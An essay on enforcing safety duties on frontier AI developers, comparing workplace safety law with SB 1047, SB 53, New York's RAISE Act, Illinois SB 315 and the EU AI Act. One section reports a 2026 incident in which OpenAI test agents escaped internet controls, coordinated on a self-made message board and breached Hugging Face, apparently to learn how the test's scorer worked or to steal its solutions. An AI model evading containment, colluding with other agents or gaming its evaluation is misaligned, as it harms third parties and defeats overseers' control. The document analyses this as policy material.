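# Enforcing reasonable-care duties on AI developers: lessons from hazardous industries

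## General safety duties and how they are enforced

A general duty sets a safety goal in law and lets the duty holder, the person or company that has to meet it, choose how. Britain and the United States have relied on such duties in most workplaces since the 1970s, alongside many detailed rules. Lawmakers now write similar duties for the companies that build the most capable AI models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required those companies to take reasonable care against catastrophic harms. The European Union's AI Act requires them to assess and mitigate "systemic risk", its term for a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Both texts leave developers to work out much of what this means in practice. Somebody else then has to decide when a developer has done too little, a problem workplace safety regulators have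 dealt with for about fifty years.

### General duties and prescriptive rules

Section 2 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to "ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health ..." of employees. It lists areas that this duty covers, including machinery, the handling of substances, and training, but gives no measurements. It also requires most employers to write down their safety policy and show it to their staff. A prescriptive rule, by contrast, specifies the measure to take, such as a guard on a particular machine or a handrail at a stated height, which an inspector can check with a tape measure.

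Section 3 extends the duty to people who are not employees. An employer must run the business so that, again as far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose those "who may be affected thereby" to risks to their health or safety. Because the section prohibits exposing people to risk, an employer can breach it before anyone is hurt.

The American counterpart is the General Duty Clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that cause, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces it. Perry (2015), in *The OSH Act*, a legal overview for the US Congress's research service, lists what the agency has to show:

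- a condition at the workplace poses a hazard to an employee;
- the employer or its industry recognises the hazard;
- the hazard is causing, or is likely to cause, death or serious physical harm;
- feasible means exist to remove the hazard or materially reduce it.

OSHA must then prove that the employer knew of the violation or should have known.

The third item is less demanding than it looks. "Likely" refers to how bad the injury would be if an accident happened. The chance of an accident hardly matters, as long as it is more than "freakish or utterly implausible". Perry's example is a health care centre where employees had a small risk of catching hepatitis B. Most people recover from the virus, but a few die, and the commission that reviews OSHA's cases decided that this was enough.

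In Britain, the general duty is the foundation for more detailed regulations. In the United States, Congress meant it to cover hazards that no specific standard addressed. An American employer can usually defend against a General Duty Clause charge by showing that it complied with a specific standard, but not if it knew the standard was inadequate. The American clause also protects only employees, which will matter for AI.

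### Why Britain chose general duties

The British Act grew out of the 1972 report of a committee that the government had appointed in 1970 under Lord Robens. The committee complained that Britain had "too much law of the wrong type". History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* quotes a count of nine main groups of statutes, with nearly 500 sets of regulations beneath them. Under two of the main Acts, a regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to final form, and one took fifteen. Yet the old system did not cover between 5 and 8 million workers, according to *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* (Sirrs, 2016). In a Commons debate, a speaker said that anyone who had worked for a fortnight in a steelworks or car plant could have told the committee about these failings in ten minutes (Hansard, 1973).

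A general duty deals with both complaints because it covers every employer and applies to a new hazard as soon as it appears. Robens had another reason, which people have argued about ever since. According to *Self‐regulation and Health and Safety*, the committee thought the old law had taught industry to rely too much on the state and too little on its own effort. The state also had few inspectors. Hansard's *Safety and health at work* records a member of the House of Lords citing the Chief Inspector of Factories, who had 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories, or about 310 factories each. With so few inspectors, the risk of getting caught could not be anyone's main reason to behave well.

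Critics thought the committee was too trusting. HSM's *Lesson in safety* (2022) quotes the writer Patrick Kinnersly, who called it a "dangerous myth" that accidents would vanish if everyone pulled together, and Robert Baldwin, who found the report's picture of rules and enforcement "distorted". The same article credits the reform with cutting work-related deaths from over 1,000 a year in the early 1970s to around a tenth of that. The law probably deserves part of the credit, but British mining and heavy industry also shrank a great deal over the same decades, and the article's author works for a safety body that exists because of the reform.

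Robens's point about slow rule-making applies easily to AI, but his faith in self-regulation applies less well. He assumed that managers and workers shared an interest in safety and were close enough to the danger to see it, and the Act accordingly gives safety representatives a right to be consulted. Nobody outside an AI company has a comparable right.

### What "reasonable" requires

Two standards recur in this field, and they are not equally strict.

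Reasonable care, the standard of negligence law, is the care that a reasonable person in the same position would take. The best-known attempt to make it precise comes from an American case of 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, and sank. Judge Learned Hand asked how likely it was that the barge would break away (P), how great the loss would be if it did (L), and what it would have cost to keep someone aboard (B). On his formula the owner is negligent if

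B < P × L.

If a precaution only lowers the probability of harm, from P₀ to P₁, it makes sense to compare its burden, B, with the expected loss it prevents, (P₀ − P₁) × L. American courts treat the formula as an aid to thinking. Juries mostly hear about what a reasonable person would do, and they don't calculate these values.

"Reasonably practicable" is the British standard, and the leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner died when the side of an underground roadway fell on him. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. An employer avoids liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Popular summaries tend to omit this weighting. East Devon District Council's *Health and safety overview*, for example, tells businesses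 to balance the risk against time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty, giving the risk no extra weight.

Suppose a precaution costs £3 million a year and would remove a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a £2 billion loss. The expected loss is £2 million a year, so under the Hand formula the company may do without the precaution. Under *Edwards* it almost certainly has to take it, because a ratio of three to two is far from gross disproportion. If the chance is really 1 in 100, the expected loss is £20 million and both standards require the precaution. If it is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is £200,000 and the ratio is fifteen to one. The company might well not have to take the precaution under either standard, though no statute fixes the ratio at which disproportion becomes gross. So the choice of standard matters when people know the probability fairly well. If experts disagree about the probability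 by a factor of a hundred, as they easily might for a catastrophe that has never happened, their disagreement matters more than the choice of standard.

### The chain of enforcement

Whichever standard applies, a duty affects a company's conduct only if the company can find out what the standard requires. An outside enforcer must also have the legal powers and competent staff to learn what the company did and prove that it fell short. The sanction must then be heavy enough that the company is better off complying.

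In the American system, as Perry describes it, industry standards and an employer's own accident records help to show which hazards count as recognised. OSHA gets its information from complaints and inspections. It issues citations and penalties, which the employer can contest before an independent commission and then in a federal appeals court. OSHA has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities. Enforcement is easier in Britain in two respects, because approved codes of practice help to spell out the standard and a reverse burden makes the defendant prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

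### Where AI resembles a hazardous industry, and where it does not

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Statutes define the category by computing power, training cost or revenue, and it includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others. Like the operator of a chemical plant or a mine, a frontier developer is a private company that profits from an activity that could hurt a great many people, and it understands that activity much better than any official does. In an interview for Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI names cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI systems as the areas for regulators to watch.

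The most obvious difference is that there are far fewer frontier AI developers than factories. An inspector with 310 factories could visit each one only rarely, while an AI regulator could in principle know every frontier developer well. But a handful of firms produce few cases, and general duties have always got much of their content from cases.

AI also has very little accident history. According to figures Perry cites, about 14,500 American workers died each year from work-related injuries in the years before the 1970 Act, and some 2.2 million suffered disabling ones. An insurer or inspector can use numbers like these to estimate P. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so estimates have to come from tests, near misses and argument.

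Most industrial safety law protects people on or near the site, but an AI model can harm people on another continent. The General Duty Clause would not protect them, since they are not employees. Section 3 of the British Act is closer to what is needed, but it covers risks to "health or safety", which do not obviously include stolen data or a disabled computer network. A lawmaker who borrows these duties for AI has to redefine the harms they cover.

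Finally, the methods change quickly. This strengthens Robens's case, because a detailed rule that takes five years to write would describe models that nobody uses any more. It also weakens the first link of the chain, because "what a competent operator would do" has a fairly settled meaning for a boiler but had hardly any for containing a swarm of AI agents before the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

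In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent here is a model that has tools and works through a long task without a person directing each step.

To measure its models' full ability to exploit software flaws, OpenAI tested them without some of the safeguards used in its public products. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, agents got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They found login credentials exposed online and used them between 11 and 13 July to compromise parts of Hugging Face's live infrastructure. They ran code on 41 of its dataset-processing workers, obtained more credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model was responsible for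 most of this activity, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made themselves. About 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the paper's authors work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

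Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring. It reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company did not know which model was behind it. Most of the other dates come from OpenAI's report and its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
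| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test run need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shuts that system down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
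| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The entries before 8 July matter most for a general duty, because compliance with such a duty depends on what the duty holder knew or should have known. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It adds that the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

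OpenAI's report also bears on the burden of precautions. The company later ran the automatic review system it uses in its products on records of the incident, and the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. Removing safeguards had a purpose, because testing a model with safeguards in place measures the effect of the safeguards. It is harder to see how having a monitor watch the agents and alert a human would have undermined the test.

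Accounts of the motive differ. Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), treats the whole affair as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. People whose systems lay in the way were equally exposed in either case, but the two explanations suggest different precautions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Removing the tasks that nobody could solve, or giving the agents an acceptable way to give up, might have done more than hiding the answers.

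Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own records. The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days on its premises, took no payment apart from free use of its models for their experiments, and did not check the claims in the company's report. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the investigators' report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they note. Hugging Face's logs are the main independent check, and they confirm the intrusion and its timing.

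The State of California has so far added only allegations. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opens a lawsuit against OpenAI, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI says that its own alert on 19 July began the investigation and that it was the one to tell Hugging Face whose agents they were, though by then Hugging Face's public notice was four days old.

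## What the laws ask of AI developers

Lawmakers have tried three kinds of safety duty for frontier AI developers. California's SB 1047 proposed a duty of reasonable care. The EU AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risk. California's later law, SB 53, requires a developer to publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits severe risks, follow it, and tell the truth about it.

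As of October 2026, California's publication duty and the European duty are in force. New York and Illinois have passed publication duties that start in 2027 and 2028. No American statute in force requires frontier developers in particular to take reasonable care, though ordinary negligence law applies to them.

### Reasonable care in SB 1047

California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047) in late August 2024. The bill covered any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

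The bill dealt only with "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

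It left "mass casualties" undefined.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The shutdown requirement is close to a prescriptive rule, since an outsider could check whether the capability exists. Most of the other requirements are general. The protocol had to contain measures that would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". A catch-all clause also required reasonable care in taking "other appropriate measures" to prevent that risk. The words "materially enabling" covered misuse, so a developer would have had to consider what a terrorist might do with the model as well as what the model might do unaided.

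Before releasing a model, or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make sure people could trace the model's actions back to it.

Section 22603(c) prohibited release "if there is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This ban depended on how dangerous the model was, whereas reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. A developer that tested diligently but missed something might have met every duty of care and still broken the ban, although a court could well have read "unreasonable risk" as a risk that a careful developer would have noticed.

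The bill named four things for a court to consider when it judged a developer's care:

- the quality of the protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- whether the protocol and its implementation were worse than, similar to or better than those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risks.

All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so matching its competitors would have helped a developer without fully protecting it. This matters because the industry is so small that every firm in it could be lax at once. The state's Attorney General would have enforced the duties in civil court, with limited powers to seek penalties before any harm occurred.

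These duties might have been awkward to apply to a real case such as the Hugging Face incident. The release ban probably would not have applied, because OpenAI was testing its models and the ban exempted "reasonable evaluation", though lawyers would no doubt have argued about whether a test with some safeguards removed was reasonable. The bill's duties of care applied at the start of training and at release, but the alert of 27 June, when on-call staff advised that the test run need not stop, came between the two. The Attorney General would probably have relied on the duty to carry out the protocol as written, or argued that a careful developer would have arranged better monitoring before training began. Either way, the state would have had to connect the lapse to a risk of mass casualties or of damage on the scale of $500 million.

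Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its coverage. He argued that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

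These objections had little to do with reasonable care as a legal standard. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue, so it does even less about small developers. The main change from the earlier bill was in the duty. Committee staff at the California State Assembly described the dilemma behind both bills in their analysis of SB 53, quoting the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Early measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared.

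### New York's bar on deployment

New York went further than California and briefly had a signed law banning dangerous releases. The legislature passed the first version of its RAISE Act in June 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A separate clause required "appropriate safeguards" against that risk. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage, through weapons of mass destruction or a model's own conduct.

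The thresholds resembled SB 1047's, at 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing. The Act also covered cheaper models if they cost over $5 million and the developer trained them on the outputs of a frontier model. This technique, called distillation, can give a small model abilities close to those of a large one, so the clause partly addressed Newsom's complaint about small models. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

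Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025, only after the legislature agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", leaving developers unable to tell what they had to do. Newsom had worried instead about which models SB 1047 covered.

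The final Act has no ban on deploying a dangerous model and no free-standing duty to implement safeguards, because the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repeals the whole earlier article and replaces it. The only remaining bar on deployment is administrative. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The legislative findings still state that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", and SB 53's findings contain almost the same sentence. Findings can help a court interpret a statute, but they don't oblige a developer to do anything.

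It isn't entirely clear whether the bar was ever in force. The first version was due to take effect ninety days after it became law, which works out at 19 March 2026. On 27 March, Hochul signed the amendment that moved the date to 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. If the bar was in force for those eight days, nobody had time to test it in court.

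### Publishing a framework and following it

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its central duty is that a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Act. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the measures that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company, such as a model getting around oversight.

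A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. It may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how well it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

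A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework duty applies only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The earlier bills counted spending on computing instead. The change spares young companies, but a start-up with rich investors and no product could train one of the world's most powerful models without being subject to the framework duty. It would still have to publish a basic report when it released the model and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

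SB 53 leaves developers to decide almost entirely how strict their frameworks are. California State Assembly committee staff wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Under the British Act of 1974, an employer with a poor written policy can still be in breach of the general duty, but SB 53 requires a written policy without imposing such a duty.

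Under a duty of reasonable care, the question about the 27 June alert would be whether a careful developer would have stopped the test. Under SB 53, the questions are whether OpenAI's own framework called for stopping it and whether OpenAI had described its practice truthfully. The state would have a simple case if OpenAI had promised in its framework to halt testing after any sign of escape, but might have no case if OpenAI had promised only to "review alerts as appropriate".

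This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. They can also weaken an existing framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But publication lets customers, journalists and rival companies see which developers promise less, and a company that has told investors how careful it is may be embarrassed to describe weaker precautions to the state. According to the Act's findings, voluntary disclosures were inconsistent and sometimes insufficient. A legal duty to publish should improve on that, though it does much less about a developer that openly sets low standards.

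New York's final Act copies most of this, including the definition of catastrophic risk and both thresholds. It requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York's wording could make a very general framework harder to defend. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that may write regulations and consider additional reporting and publication requirements, so developers' duties could grow without another vote in the legislature. The Attorney General can sue for breaches, including a large developer's failure to comply with its own framework.

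Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as largely modelled on the California and New York laws, with the addition of annual independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk in the same opening words. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties on state disclosure and whistleblower protection take effect on 1 January 2027, and those on frameworks and audits follow a year later. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to government agencies, lists the Illinois Attorney General as the only enforcer.

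Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers operate their most advanced models nationwide. That seems right for what developers have to publish, since a company is unlikely to write one framework for Illinois and another for California. But the states have harmonised only the duty to have a framework, and developers can still make their frameworks as different from one another's as they like.

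### The European duty to assess and mitigate

The EU AI Act imposes a substantive duty and covers more models than the American laws do. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs). This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the presumption applies to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, although none of the American laws described above would cover it.

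A provider, the Act's word for a company that develops a model and places it on the European market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. At that point it can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or reach justify it. The Act therefore uses computing power as a first filter, whereas SB 1047 and SB 53 exclude any model below their thresholds, which was part of Newsom's complaint.

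Article 55 then imposes four duties on the provider:

- to evaluate the model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
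- to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The second duty is the closest thing in force to a general safety duty for frontier AI. Unlike the American laws, it sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of harm. Systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they can spread at scale.

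Article 55 also has no equivalent of "reasonable" or "reasonably practicable". Read literally, "mitigate" could mean reducing a risk slightly or removing nearly all of it. Unlike British law, with its test of gross disproportion, the article has no test for when a provider has done enough. Most of the detail comes from the EU Code, a voluntary code of practice that providers can use to show compliance.

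The Act may also leave a gap for models that a company uses only in-house. Its duties fall on companies that place a model on the market, so lawyers can argue about whether they cover an unreleased model, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face activity. SB 53 is clearer because it expressly requires developers' frameworks to address internal use.

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

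### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress had passed no comparable law by early October 2026, and the White House has worked hard to block the states' laws. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order also puts some of the states' federal funding at risk.

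In March 2026 the administration again called for a federal law to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026) reports that six Democratic senators responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to cancel the December executive order. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. That takes an Act of Congress, or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, so SB 53 still binds developers.

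Another order in June 2026 created a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments. It explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

Lawmakers have proposed stronger requirements, particularly since the Hugging Face incident. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two bipartisan bills from July. The Frontier Act would require audits and assessments that depend on a company's revenue and resources, and would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to shut them down, much as SB 1047 would have.

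Senators have revived the idea of a reasonable-care duty. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in mid-September that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a federal "duty of care". Under it, the commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it takes reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send in government auditors to test its products. The senators were also discussing letting the government block the release of unsafe models, a decision companies could challenge in federal court. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable".

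The same draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, as Stan (2026) also reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If those risks include the catastrophic ones, SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 could all lose much of their force. Developers would then face a stricter duty on paper, but one federal department would replace three state attorneys general as the enforcer. According to WLRN, the president who oversees that department has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

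Trump has also suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. WLRN expected nothing substantive from Congress soon, because the House was about to leave until after the midterm elections. Three Senate Democrats, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, have nonetheless introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) presents as part of the same push for federal oversight. Republicans control the Senate, so the bill needs their support to advance.

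### The duties compared

| Law | Main duty | Threshold | Start date | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Take reasonable care against critical harm; do not release a model at unreasonable risk | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Never became law (veto, September 2024) | Attorney General |
| RAISE Act, first version, New York | Do not deploy a model at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing, or a distilled model over $5 million | Signed December 2025; amendment of March 2026 replaced it | Attorney General |
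| SB 53, California | Publish a framework, follow it and speak truthfully about it | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million of yearly revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 | Attorney General |
| RAISE Act, final version, New York | As SB 53, plus a disclosure statement to the state | As SB 53 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements |
| SB 315, Illinois | As SB 53, plus annual independent audits | "Large frontier developers" | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | Attorney General |
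| AI Act, Article 55, EU | Assess and mitigate systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOPs | In force since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | AI Office |

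## Whether a duty of reasonable care gives fair notice

A developer that wants to obey a duty like SB 1047's or Article 55's has to guess what a court will require. This raises the issue of fair notice, the legal principle that the state may not punish anyone under a law that did not let them know what it required.

The fair-notice objection is stronger for AI than for most industries, because frontier developers have little settled practice to follow and no court has decided a similar case. A developer may learn how much care was enough only after something has gone wrong and a judge or jury has ruled.

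Once a harm has happened, it looks more predictable than it did before. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, people judged whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution. Others considered parallel evidence in a mock trial set after a flood, and most found the city negligent for not taking the same precaution. Jurors in an AI case might be more prone to this effect, since they would have no record of uneventful years to weigh against the one disaster.

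### What critics said of SB 1047

Industry groups made this argument early. As it stood in March 2024, the bill would have required developers to follow "industry best practices". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), quotes a coalition that found it "unclear what will qualify" as such. Chamber of Progress, another opponent, complained that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones", including harm other people did with the model.

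The committee partly agreed. It called the language "arguably overly vague" and worried that reasonableness, though a common standard in tort law, appeared in too many of the bill's definitions. The bill's author had deliberately left the guidance open because the field would keep changing.

These critics were attacking a harsher bill than the one the governor vetoed. The March text required a developer to certify, under penalty of perjury, any finding that its model had no hazardous capability. By August the legislature had dropped the perjury clause and limited penalties in cases without harm or imminent risk, according to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a supporter's commentary on the amended bill. The legislature had also replaced the stricter requirement of "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care, the ordinary common-law standard.

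The August text also required each developer to write its safety protocol "in an objective manner", with enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. This partly answers the objection, because each developer would have had specific rules to follow. But a developer that fully followed its protocol could still have lost in court if the protocol was not good enough.

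### How much vagueness American law allows

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process prohibits punishment under a law so vague that people have to guess at its meaning, or that officials can enforce however they like. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), when it struck down a wartime ban on "unreasonable" prices for necessities. A grocer could not work out what sugar price would be too high. A developer's lawyer would argue that "unreasonable risk" is just as vague.

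*Nash v. United States* (1913) is the main authority on the other side. The defendants, men in the turpentine trade, were charged with crimes under an antitrust statute that, as the Court read it, banned only "undue" restraints of trade. They argued that nobody could know in advance which restraints were undue. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that a person's fate often depends on whether he judges a matter of degree as a jury later will. A fatal act, for instance, may be murder, manslaughter or an accident, depending on how dangerous common experience would show it to be in the circumstances the person knew.

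The Court has stood by Holmes's principle, although his example helps developers a little because there is not much common experience of frontier AI. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it struck down a sentencing clause that made judges estimate the risk of an imagined typical version of a crime. But it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A court applying SB 1047 would have looked at a real model and a real protocol, even if nobody could put a firm number on the risk.

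Businesses get less protection than individuals. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local ordinance that required a licence to sell goods "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It explained when courts should be more or less tolerant of vague language:

- They should be more tolerant of economic regulation, because a business can read the law before it acts and may be able to ask officials what it means.
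- They should be more tolerant of civil penalties than of criminal ones, because a mistake costs the defendant less.
- A requirement that the defendant acted knowingly can make up for some vagueness.
- They should be stricter if the law might deter people from exercising a constitutional right, such as free speech.

Most of this favours the state in a case against a frontier developer. SB 1047 provided for civil penalties, and the companies it covered can afford good lawyers. The developer's best argument for a stricter test is free speech.

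### The challenge to Colorado's duty of care

In April, xAI (2026), which develops the Grok models, raised the speech argument in a lawsuit against Colorado over a state law due to take effect on 30 June 2026. The law required developers to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. A violation could cost $20,000.

xAI's complaint objected that the statute defined neither "reasonable care" nor "reasonably foreseeable". It also argued that efforts to rebalance a model have no "logical end point", so a developer could not tell when it had done enough. xAI claimed that the choices a developer makes about what a model will say, when designing and training it, were speech, and that the state had to write its rules "with narrow specificity".

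The statute let Colorado's Attorney General make rules to implement it. Under *Hoffman Estates*, this power can count in a law's favour, because officials can use it to clarify what the law means. xAI thought it made the vagueness worse, because the Attorney General would decide both what the law meant and whom to sue.

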